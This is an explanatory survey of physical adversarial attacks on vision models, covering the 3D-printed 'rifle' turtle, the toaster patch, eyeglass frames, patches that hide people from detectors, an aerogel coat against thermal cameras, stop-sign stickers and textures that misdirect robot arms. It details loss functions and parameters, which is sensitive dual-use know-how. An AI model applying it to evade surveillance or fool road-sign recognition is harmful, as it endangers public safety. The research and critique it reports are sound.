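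Athalye and colleagues tested the method on the first 1,000 pictures of ImageNet's validation set, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each. The transformations, meant to imitate printing a picture and photographing it, included zooms from 0.9 to 1.4, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, small changes in brightness, noise, and any shift that kept the picture in the frame. For each adversarial picture, the researchers drew 1,000 new transformations and counted how often Inception-v3 gave the chosen label.

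The average was 96.4%, and the lowest figure for any picture was 80.1%. Inception-v3 gave the correct label in 0.9% of views of the altered pictures, compared with 70.0% for the unaltered pictures under the same transformations. The transformations alone therefore caused some errors, but almost none of those errors produced the wanted label. The transformations imitated the effects of printing and photographing a picture, but this test used no printer or camera.

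### From a flat picture to a painted surface

Rotating a solid object brings new parts of its surface into view and hides others, whereas rotating a flat picture only moves and stretches what is already visible. A perturbation to one photograph of a turtle therefore does not clearly correspond to any change to the turtle itself. In October 2017, Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok extended EOT to solid objects by changing what the attacker optimises, and they presented the work at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning.

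The variable x is now the object's texture, a flat picture that a computer wraps around a 3D model to colour its surface. The shape stays the same. The transformation t includes everything between the texture and the classifier: the object's rotation, its distance from the camera, perspective and the background.

The difficulty is that ordinary rendering software produces a picture but no gradients. Athalye and colleagues got round this by noting that once the pose is fixed, each pixel in the rendered view is a fixed mix of a few points on the texture. They used the renderer only to find out which texture points appear in which pixels. The view can then be written as

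t(x) = Mx + b

where M is a large table of weights, almost all of them zero, and b adds the background.

For example, suppose a texture has just three points, A, B and C, and a view has four pixels. The first pixel shows the background, the second shows A, the third shows an equal mix of A and B, and the fourth shows B. Point C is hidden on the far side of the object. If the gradient entries for the four pixels are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3, then A receives 0.1 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.3. B receives half of 0.4 minus 0.3, which is −0.1. C receives nothing, so its colour depends only on other poses.

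Each gradient step used a batch of 40 poses, at least 8 of them new. The rest could be reused from earlier steps, presumably because the renderer must run again to find M for each new pose.

The researchers also had to keep the turtle looking like a turtle. A limit on the texture itself would be a poor measure of this, since a change on the underside of a shell may hardly ever be visible. They therefore measured the difference between the original and altered objects as they appear in the rendered views. They used LAB, a way of writing colours as numbers in which equal distances look about equally large to people. The quantity to minimise is

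E[ −log P(y | t(x′)) + λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖² ]

This is the trade-off in Carlini and Wagner's formula, averaged over many views, and λ sets how much the visible difference counts.

In a first simulated test, the group made 100 adversarial textures, one for each of 20 randomly chosen wrong labels on each of five 3D models. They tried four values of λ for each. Inception-v3 then classified each object from 100 new random views. On average, it gave the chosen wrong label 84.0% of the time and the correct label 1.7% of the time. The 2018 version of the paper used 200 simulated objects and reported an average of 83.4% for the chosen wrong label.

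The success rates behind these averages varied widely between objects. Most textures worked in nearly all views, but a minority were less reliable to varying degrees, and in the first test the worst never produced the target label.

### Allowing for the printer and the camera

Printing an object introduces errors that a simulation can leave out. The researchers used commercial full-colour 3D printing, and the printed colours differed noticeably from the digital texture. The errors also varied from print to print, so correcting for those in one print wouldn't reliably have fixed the others. The researchers therefore treated colour error as another random transformation and looked for a texture that would fool the classifier despite it.

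The table shows the ranges for the printed objects. EOT drew each value evenly from its range, and colours run from 0 to 1.

| What varies | Range | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | Viewpoint |
| Shift across or up and down | −0.05 to 0.05 | Viewpoint |
| Rotation | Any | Viewpoint |
| Background colour | 0.1 to 1.0 in each channel | Surroundings |
| Brightness, added | −0.15 to 0.15 | Lighting |
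| Brightness, multiplied | 0.5 to 2.0 | Lighting |
| Each colour channel, added | −0.15 to 0.15 | Printing error |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | 0.7 to 1.3 | Printing error |
| Random noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | Camera noise |

The lighting and noise vary too widely for a pattern that depends on exact pixel values to work. If a point on the texture has a brightness of 0.4, multiplying it by 0.5 to 2.0 gives anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the added term widens this to between 0.05 and 0.95. The strongest noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps on the 256-step scale, far more than the whole perturbation on Goodfellow's panda.

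The farthest simulated camera is only 1.2 times as far from the turtle as the nearest, whereas Lu's group had varied the distance by a factor of three. So although EOT covered every rotation of the turtle, the turtle is weak evidence about what a car's camera would record while approaching a sign.

The wide ranges also required a larger perturbation, because large errors in colour can hide faint differences in the texture. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its errors, would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

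### Two hundred photographs

The group printed a turtle and a baseball. They chose the target labels at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, and photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints. Any of ImageNet's five turtle labels counted as correct for the turtle. The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects in every one of a large number of photographs.

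| Object | Wanted label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The turtle's 82% is close to the average for the simulated objects, so moving from the renderer to a real camera seems to have weakened the attack only slightly. The attack worked much less often on the baseball, but 59% is still a remarkable rate for one particular label out of 1,000, especially one unrelated to baseballs. The classifier labelled every photo of the unaltered prints correctly, so awkward angles and poor printing can't explain the errors.

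When the turtle was not labelled a rifle, the next most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". Misclassified photographs of the baseball were often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The turtle's texture had apparently moved the picture towards a group of related labels, not only "rifle". The turtle may therefore set off a system that raises an alarm for any weapon more than 82% of the time, since several of the other labels would also trigger it.

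The researchers walked around the objects and moved them up and down while taking the photographs, and they explain in a footnote to the 2018 version that this is why they don't call the viewpoints random. If the 100 viewpoints had been random, the uncertainty from the sample size would put the turtle's true rate between about 73% and 88%. Since they were not, the result also depends on which angles the photographers happened to choose.

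Athalye and colleagues say EOT will fail if the attacker is allowed too small a perturbation or needs the image to work under too wide a range of transformations. For example, no attack could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value. They also don't guarantee that an attack will work in conditions outside the range the attacker chose. The turtle was still classified as a rifle in three photographs with very different lighting, but the researchers call their model of the camera and its surroundings crude.

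### How the story grew

The turtle became famous through stronger claims than these numbers support. LabSix, the group that made it, announced it in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), which states that Inception-v3 labels the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint". The caption to the opening figure of the October paper uses the same phrase. "From most viewpoints" would have been accurate, because 18 of the 100 photographs of the turtle in the paper's own results got some other label. So did 41 of the 100 photographs of the baseball, which LabSix likewise said was classified as an espresso at every angle.

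The announcement reports that the objects still fooled the classifier in front of backgrounds that suited their true identity, for example when the turtle was underwater or the baseball was in a mitt. An underwater background might have helped the classifier recognise the turtle, because rifles are rarely seen there, but in the photographs shown it didn't. LabSix gives no success rate for these backgrounds.

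The MIT CSAIL news item *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects* goes further, claiming that the team could get an object classified as anything they wanted. It says the network could be made to miss a gun or classify a bomb as a tomato. The team did not print a gun or a bomb, and their turtle caused a false alarm rather than hiding a weapon.

The method could in principle make a classifier mislabel a rifle, and getting any wrong label for a rifle should be easier than getting one chosen label for a turtle. But a real weapon has its own shape and materials, so someone would have to cover one with the texture and photograph it to see whether this works. "Anything they want" is also hard to reconcile with the simulated object that never received its target label.

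MIT CSAIL also suggests that the method might make an object "entirely invisible". That would require attacking a detector, as Lu's group tried to do, rather than a classifier like Inception-v3.

According to the same news item, the team had no evidence that anyone was using such objects, and 3D printing was slow, complicated and expensive. The team also pointed out that airport security scans bags with X-rays. A painted pattern designed for a colour camera would probably make little difference to an X-ray picture.

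The press called the classifier "Google's software", as Vanian (2017) does in *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*. Google researchers had designed Inception-v3, but the group attacked an openly available copy, with access to all its weights and gradients, rather than a live Google service. Whether an attacker could fool a live service without its gradients was a separate problem.

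Vanian also wrongly suggests that the researchers altered a photograph of a turtle and then printed it in 3D. They optimised the texture over simulated views from the start, which is why the printed turtle worked. Citing an interview with Athalye, he reports that the changes to the image were unrecognisable to the human eye, but the paper describes many of its adversarial examples as imperceptibly different from the originals and others as noticeably altered. It requires only that people can still identify the object.

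Athalye told Vanian that image-recognition tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford also misclassified the turtle, and he guessed that most others would. The article gives no figures and doesn't specify whether those tools labelled the turtle a rifle or made some other error. Others tried to repeat the work by Athalye and colleagues for a 2018 reproducibility challenge. Code is enough to check the simulations, but checking the turtle requires the printed object and a camera. The success rates for the turtle come from one network and one set of photographs, so they don't establish how a 2026 model would label it.

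### Textures that mislead robots

By 2026, researchers were applying the same method to models that control robots. These models turn a camera image into a movement of the robot's arm, so a misleading texture can make the robot do the wrong thing. Because the view changes as the arm moves, a pattern that works from only one angle is much less useful.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked four vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with an image. They tested the models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. The simulator provides no gradients for an object's colours, so the researchers drew the object with a second renderer that provides them and pasted it into the simulated scene. Like the formula Mx + b, this separates the surface the attacker controls from the unchanged background.

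A texture that works in one frame may not spoil a task that lasts for hundreds of frames. Chen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to frames where the picture was changing quickly. In one example, the frame where the robot grasps the object had a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 at the start. This weighting raised the average failure rate of the model OpenVLA from 82.1%, when all frames counted equally, to 88.1%.

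Without an attack, OpenVLA failed at 24.1% of the tasks. Random noise on the object's surface raised this only to 31.1%, so most of the increase under attack came from the optimised pattern, not from the object looking odd. The attack raised the failure rate of π0.5, the most reliable of the four models on clean objects, from 2.8% to 69.3%. The highest rate, 96.7%, was for OpenVLA on one group of tasks, in an attack that tried to steer the arm along a chosen wrong path. That figure counts every failed task, whether or not the arm followed the path, so it isn't comparable with the 82% for the turtle.

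All these results come from simulation. Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed objects and tested them with a real robot arm, running 100 trials for each task. When an adversarial texture covered the object, the robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials, depending on the conditions. Flat adversarial patches made with EOT caused failures in 49.8% to 56.6%, and patches made without it in 40.8% to 50.8%. The texture therefore caused more failures than a flat patch, even when both were made with EOT.

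The simulated attacks worked less well on models they were not made for. Textures optimised for OpenVLA made its close relative OpenVLA-OFT fail 61.5% to 70.6% of tasks, but made π0.5 fail only 27.8% to 36.5%, which is still many times its normal failure rate. An attacker without access to the robot's own model would do best to optimise the texture on a model from the same family.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, studied robots with a camera on the wrist, where the view changes with every movement of the arm. They optimised the texture of a mustard bottle so that a simulated robot trained to reach for a can of tomato soup would reach for the bottle instead. This drew the arm towards the bottle and kept the texture in view. An attack designed only to disturb the robot's movements was almost useless, because the bottle soon left the camera's view and the robot recovered.

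The researchers also addressed the problem of distance that Lu's group had raised. A distant camera can record only coarse patterns, while a nearby one can also record fine detail, and optimising for all distances at once can create conflicting demands on the texture. Lee and colleagues began with distant views and gradually moved closer, setting the coarse pattern before adding detail. In simulation, this redirected the robot to the bottle in an average of 80.4% of trials across starting distances of 25 to 80 centimetres. Mixing all the distances from the start achieved 73.7%, and going from near to far achieved 67.0%.

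Angle still made a large difference. In a separate simulated comparison, the textured object redirected the robot in 78.0% of trials when the camera looked almost straight at it, but in only 34.2% at the most oblique angles. The success rate of a flat patch fell from 73.0% to 10.6%. Covering a solid object with the pattern made the attack less sensitive to angle, but neither attack worked reliably from every viewpoint.

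For the real-world test, the researchers printed a cube and a cylinder and tried each 30 times in two settings. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in the matching simulations. Although they had varied the lighting during optimisation, the rate dropped to 37% in one setting and 33% in the other when they lit the scene with a constantly changing LED monitor.

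## The toaster sticker: patches that work in any scene

The flat patches used for comparison in the robot experiments derive from a sticker that Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google published in *Adversarial Patch* in December 2017. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then laid a printed sticker on the table and photographed the scene again. VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view.

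The panda and the turtle were themselves altered, but only slightly, to make the classifier mislabel them. Brown and colleagues leave the banana unaltered and put no limit on how conspicuous the patch may be. Anyone can see the sticker, but an attacker can reuse it without knowing the scene in advance and can put the pattern online for others to print.

Brown and colleagues argue that the sticker's visibility hardly hinders an attacker. Many systems process images that no person checks, and someone who does notice the sticker may take it for art.

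### How to compute a patch

The method of Brown and colleagues begins with an operation, A(p, x, l, t), that applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to a patch p and then pastes the patch over a photograph x at location l. A mask determines which pixels belong to the patch, so the patch can have any shape.

Suppose a photograph is a row of five pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and the patch has two pixels, 0.9 and 0.0. Turning the patch upside down and pasting it at the third position gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The patch replaces the old values 0.5 and 0.6, whereas an ordinary perturbation would have raised or lowered them slightly.

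The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))], with x, l and t drawn at random

where ŷ is the label she wants. This is Expectation over Transformation, the method behind the turtle, but the average now also runs over photographs and places. The steps are otherwise the same as for the turtle. In each round, the attacker pastes the current patch into a new batch of random photographs, runs them through the classifier, and uses the averaged gradients to adjust the patch.

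The search adjusts only the patch, not the photographs or the network's weights. A pattern that works only with a banana on a table will fail when the next batch shows dogs and sailing boats, so the search favours patterns that work against any background.

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already described universal perturbations, single patterns that make a classifier mislabel almost any picture they are added to. But as Brown and colleagues point out, those patterns change every pixel, and Moosavi-Dezfooli's group gave no results in the physical world. To change every pixel, an attacker has to alter the image after the camera has taken it. A patch changes only a small part of the picture, but can change it by any amount, so the attacker can place it in front of the camera instead.

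### Tests on five networks

Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the white-box tests, they optimised a patch on one network, or on all five together, and tested it on the same networks. To imitate an attacker without access to the model, they optimised a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 randomly chosen test pictures and counted how often the classifier labelled the picture "toaster".

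The researchers also pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. This comparison matters because a photograph with a toaster in it arguably deserves the label. The toaster picture did much worse than the optimised patches, so the patches can't succeed merely by showing the classifier a toaster.

Brown and colleagues contrast their result with a 2017 attack that fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32-pixel pictures by changing a single pixel in each. That attack accepted any wrong label, had access to the model, and chose a new pixel for every picture. A patch must cover much more of the picture to produce one particular label on an unfamiliar network, in any scene and at any location.

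The researchers also disguised some patches. They made a patch resemble a tie-dye pattern by penalising the Euclidean distance between the two, then cut it into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its power to fool the classifiers.

All of these tests used digital pictures. For the physical test, the group printed the patch on a standard colour printer and put it into real scenes, including the one with the banana. They give no success rate for the printed patch, only examples and a video. VGG16 was also one of the five networks they used to make the patch, so the banana photograph shows a white-box attack.

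Brown and colleagues found that the sticker did worse on Demitasse, a phone app for image recognition whose model it wasn't made for. There it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. They also advise, in the instructions for their printable version, keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Yet they claim in their introduction that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the camera angle or the type of classifier. Their digital tests support part of that claim, but the Demitasse result and the limit on tilt are evidence against the rest.

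### Eyeglass frames and printable colours

Brown and colleagues suspect that their patch lost some of its effect on the phone because they hadn't optimised it for printing. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had done so earlier, in *Accessorize to a crime* (2016). They computed patterns for eyeglass frames, printed them, and wore them in front of a face-recognition system. The frames let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. Most of the work assumed access to the system, though they also demonstrated similar techniques without it.

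The eyeglass frames are effectively a patch, since they cover a small part of the picture with a visible pattern. They are also less conspicuous than a toaster sticker, because glasses on a face don't look suspicious. But Brown and colleagues note that each pair was made for one attacker's face and a fixed orientation, so it couldn't be expected to work for anyone else.

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up by Sharif's group, lists as a design goal that an off-the-shelf printer could produce the frames. This restricts the colours an attacker can use, because a printer can reproduce only some of the mixtures of red, green and blue that an image file can specify. If an attack depends on a bright green that comes out dull, the printed pattern is no longer the one the attacker optimised.

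In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to see how printing had changed them. On average, the scanned colours were about 46% less vivid than the intended ones.

To account for the printer's limited colours, Sharif's group added a penalty called the non-printability score, which compares each pixel's colour with a list of printable colours. A pixel adds almost nothing to the penalty if it is close to any colour on the list, and a lot if it is far from all of them. The attacker minimises this penalty along with the rest of the loss, which moves the pattern towards printable colours. According to Shrestha and colleagues, most later papers have used a generic list of colours rather than one measured from the printer in question.

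### Does a detector still find the banana?

Brown and colleagues explain the toaster sticker by how ImageNet classifiers learn. A training picture may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which item is most salient. On their account, the patch works by being far more salient to the network than any real object. If this is right, the patch should affect an object detector much less, because a detector can label a toaster and a banana in the same picture. They predicted that a detector would label the patch a toaster and that the rest of the picture would be unaffected.

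Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a way around this. They attacked the detector YOLOv3, which divides a picture into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box has a confidence score for containing an object and a probability for every label. Lee and Kolter used projected gradient descent to make a patch that raises the detector's loss on all the objects really in the picture. This loss is highest when the detector misses every object. They averaged it over many photographs, locations, sizes, small rotations and levels of brightness, and gave the patch no label to imitate.

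They compared their patch with DPatch, an earlier method that trains a patch to make the detector report the patch itself as the object. The table gives the detector's mean average precision on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. This score, out of 100, combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box is right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The score also depends on how confident the detector must be before its boxes are included, so the table has one row for each confidence threshold.

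| Minimum confidence | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

During optimisation, the patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a picture of 416 by 416, or about 4% to 8% of the area. Lee and Kolter describe a fall in the score from 55.4 to single digits, but this compares the unpatched score in the first row of the table with the patched score in the last. Within a row, the patch lowers the score by about 75% to 82%.

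DPatch did only marginally better than a random image, so much of its effect seems to come from pasting anything at all into the picture. Lee and Kolter observed that YOLOv3 often detected the DPatch with high confidence and still found the other objects. (DPatch had looked stronger in its original tests because its pixel values could go outside the range that a real image can hold.)

Brown's prediction therefore holds fairly well for patches designed to be detected as an object, but not for those meant to stop the detector from finding other objects. Salience may explain why a classifier labels an image "toaster", but it isn't the only thing a patch can exploit. The detector's output for one part of the picture evidently depends on other parts too.

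Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. In natural light, it suppressed detections, including those of moving objects, as long as the patch was steady. It had less effect on objects farther away. When the patch was off to the side, the researchers had to enlarge it to suppress detections of distant objects, and detections with high enough confidence still remained. They suggest that a sign on the pavement could stop a self-driving car from detecting pedestrians and other cars. That would require a patch that works at a range of distances from a moving camera, and a webcam demonstration without success rates is weak evidence that this is possible.

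### Hiding the person who holds the patch

An attacker who only wants to hide herself can carry the pattern. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch on a sheet of paper. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the detector could not identify the person holding the sheet. Later groups put the pattern on T-shirts and other clothes, which bend as the wearer moves.

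A loss for a printed pattern of this kind can combine three terms:

L = L_detection + a · L_smoothness + b · L_printability

The attacker minimises L, and the constants a and b set how much the last two terms count.

The detection term measures how strongly the detector still responds to the person. Zhu and colleagues consider only boxes that overlap the person sufficiently, which excludes bystanders, and use the highest object score among them. If three such boxes have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the search lowers the first score until it falls below 0.6, then starts lowering the second. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because one confident box is enough for the detector to find the person.

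The smoothness term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a common version, total variation, each pixel contributes

√((difference from the pixel below)² + (difference from the pixel to the right)²)

If a pixel has brightness 0.5, the one below it 0.8 and the one to its right 0.1, the differences are 0.3 and −0.4, and the pixel adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to the total variation. A pixel in an area of uniform colour adds zero. The optimiser tends to produce fine speckle, which a camera blurs away at a distance. A smoother pattern loses less to this blurring.

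Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework*, measured what such terms contribute in a simulated attack with patterned cars. Their full method pushed the detector's confidence in the car below 50% in 82.1% of trials on one group of detectors. Removing the smoothness term lowered the figure to 67.9%, so that term strengthens the attack and isn't there just for appearance. Removing the detection term lowered it to 41.7%. The attack still worked in those trials because the loss also had a term that disturbs the detector's inner layers.

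The printability term is the same penalty used to design the eyeglass frames. It is useless against a thermal camera, which records heat, not colour, so an attacker who wants to hide from one needs a different material.

### Coats, cars and decals in 2026

For this purpose, Zhu and colleagues sewed and taped 36 squares of aerogel, a good heat insulator, to the inside of a light coat. Each square is 6 centimetres wide and appears black to a thermal camera, but the coat looks normal in ordinary light. Colours couldn't be varied, so the optimiser adjusted the position and angle of each square on a simulated person seen from all sides.

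Eight volunteers wore the coats in front of a thermal camera at 3, 5 and 7 metres and turned on the spot. The table shows how often YOLOv9 failed to find the wearer with a confidence of at least 0.7.

| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Squares placed by the optimiser | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The control in the middle row shows that insulation alone hides some people, but most of the effect comes from how it is arranged. Adding more insulation didn't help in simulation, where 60 squares did slightly worse than 36. The confidence threshold favours the attacker, because a system that accepted less confident detections would miss fewer people.

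The coat worked from every angle, but its success rate fell from 81% to 61% when the wearer crossed their arms, and it dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. Hot weather is also a problem, because the aerogel is then nearly as warm as the body.

These results are all for the detector Zhu's group used to design the coat. The same coat hid people from YOLOv8, a close relative of that detector, in 50.1% of the images, and from a differently built detector called DINO in only 18.6%. A second coat, designed on three detectors, raised these rates to 68.3% and 57.3%, although neither YOLOv8 nor DINO was among the three. An attacker without access to the detector she will face therefore needs several varied ones to design the coat on.

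Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with cars. An attack designed on two closely related detectors worked poorly against others, and choosing two dissimilar ones improved it a lot. Using four detectors helped further, but a fifth added almost nothing. They covered a 1:18 scale model car with a pattern designed on four detectors and photographed it in various conditions. The attack succeeded in 65.7% to 72.8% of cases, depending on the group of detectors, which was about ten percentage points lower than in simulations. The success rate was lowest against the four detectors used in the design, which suggests that those four were harder to fool than the rest.

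The patterns on the coat and the model car cover most of their surfaces. Shrestha and colleagues tested a patch more like the toaster sticker, a flat decal two metres wide on the roof or cargo bed of a vehicle, viewed by a simulated camera 19 to 63 metres up. They restricted the decal to the colours that their printer had produced on the chart, and compared it with an ordinary printed design of the same size.

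The decal was nearly useless against four object detectors. It hid 2.9% to 5.3% of the vehicles that each detector had found without it, but the ordinary design hid 1.1% to 4.9%. Without this comparison, the attack would have seemed slightly effective. Many published success rates for attacks on detectors have no such control, and Shrestha and colleagues rightly warn that these rates are difficult to interpret.

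Some models that label every pixel separately were easier to fool. One of them, DeepLabv3, missed 76.8% of the vehicles when they carried the decal and 17.3% when they carried the ordinary design. On most of the others, the decal's advantage was below 20 percentage points.

A decal limited to the printer's dull colours was weaker than one using an idealised set of colours against two of the four detectors, but stronger against three of the six pixel-labelling models with a fixed list of labels. The dull colours were therefore not the main obstacle. The particular hues mattered more than how vivid or numerous they were, and the researchers can't explain why.

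Requiring the decal to work everywhere weakened it much more. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, with no restriction on colour. These patches made one of the pixel-labelling models miss 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single unrestricted patch, made for all vehicles and views, made it miss only 6.5%. An example of a patch that hides a whole vehicle may therefore come from an attack on that one picture, and may be poor evidence of how well a printed sticker would work.

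Finally, the group put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above, at distances that imitate a flying camera. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes, the detector found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. The attack succeeded only once, at a closer distance outside that range. With so few trials, its true success rate within the range could still be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% predicted in simulation, so the test can't show that printing weakened the attack. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles. Of the earlier groups that tried printed patches against overhead cameras, one reported that the attack carried over to real cars, while two others found it much harder in the physical world than on a computer.

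## The stop sign with stickers: attacks on road signs

A road sign stands unguarded in public, and a car's software may act on it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". Unlike the toaster sticker, which adds something new to a scene, these stickers change the label of the object they are stuck to. The researchers shaped them to look like graffiti, which is common on signs and which most people ignore.

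### Photographs and a mask

The method is called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)], with xᵢ drawn at random

Here xᵢ is a picture of the sign, f is the classifier, and J is the loss for the attacker's target label y*. NPS is the non-printability score used for the eyeglass frames, and λ sets the weight given to the size of the change.

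M is the mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. If the perturbation for four pixels is +0.3, −0.5, +0.2 and +0.1 and the mask is 0, 1, 1, 0, only the −0.5 and the +0.2 remain. The mask keeps the change off the background, which the attacker can't control, and gives it the outline of stickers. Tᵢ fits the change to each photograph, so if the sign is tilted, the stickers are too.

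Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the position of the stickers affected how well they worked, so they ran the optimisation twice. In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign, and they measured the size of the change by adding up the changes to all the pixels (the ℓ1 distance). By that measure, changing one pixel by 0.4 counts the same as changing four pixels by 0.1 each. The Euclidean distance would be 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which favours spreading the change out. With the ℓ1 distance, the optimiser puts the change where it helps most, so the first pass showed which parts of the sign were most vulnerable. The researchers then placed a sticker-shaped mask over those parts and optimised again with the Euclidean distance.

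Averaging over pictures resembles Expectation over Transformation, the method behind the turtle, but that method uses only simulated views. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added simulated changes in cropping and brightness. They argue that simulated views can miss subtle physical effects. This is plausible, but they did not make a comparison set of stickers using only simulated views. Their photographs also showed the sign without stickers, so they still had to simulate how printed stickers would look on it.

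### Fifteen positions and a drive past

The researchers made white-box attacks on two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN is tiny compared with Inception-v3, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It distinguishes 17 kinds of American sign and got 91% of its test pictures right. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, replacing the stop signs with American ones, and it scored 95.7%.

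For the stationary test, the group photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming from about 250 feet away until they passed it, and then classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the label the group intended, and a picture counted only if the classifier got the unaltered sign right under the same conditions.

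| Alteration | Classifier | Wanted label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Each stationary percentage comes from only 15 photographs, and some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stickered sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. GTSRB-CNN, by contrast, often gave the wrong label a probability above 95%.

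The drive-by test also made the attack easier, because neither classifier had to find the sign. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in the optimisation. When they later cropped at random, keeping most or all of the sign in the picture, the success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. However, any wrong label for a stop sign could be dangerous, and the classifiers still gave one 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

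### Can the stickers fool a detector?

Lu's group at Illinois, who had argued in July 2017 that adversarial signs hardly mattered to a moving car, objected to the cropping. In October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard object detectors on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. They used YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each one. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts because they thought the result too obvious to need significance testing.

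They argued that nobody needs a classifier for neatly cropped road signs, because a car's camera records a whole street. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it also removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the stickers had supposedly overcome. A detector draws its own box, usually slightly misaligned with the sign, so the stickers appear in a slightly different place in the box each time. It may also use the sign's surroundings. The classifiers worked on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker probably has more pixels to overcome.

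The stickers had been optimised for two small classifiers and not for either detector, so the experiment tested whether they would transfer. They did not, but the result leaves open whether stickers made for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues accepted that detectors might not be immune, and claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled one.

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues replied within months, in December 2017. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* announced a stop sign with stickers that YOLO detected only from about 3 or 4 feet away, too close for a car to react. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account. YOLO v2 predicts 1,805 boxes for each picture. The attack uses a new loss, the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes, and lowers it until no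 box passes the detector's threshold.

The first attempts failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu's argument about shifting boxes would suggest. The researchers therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of optimisation. They simulated these changes instead of photographing them, because fitting the stickers to real photographs had become too complicated. They also added a smoothness term, which made the pattern work from farther away.

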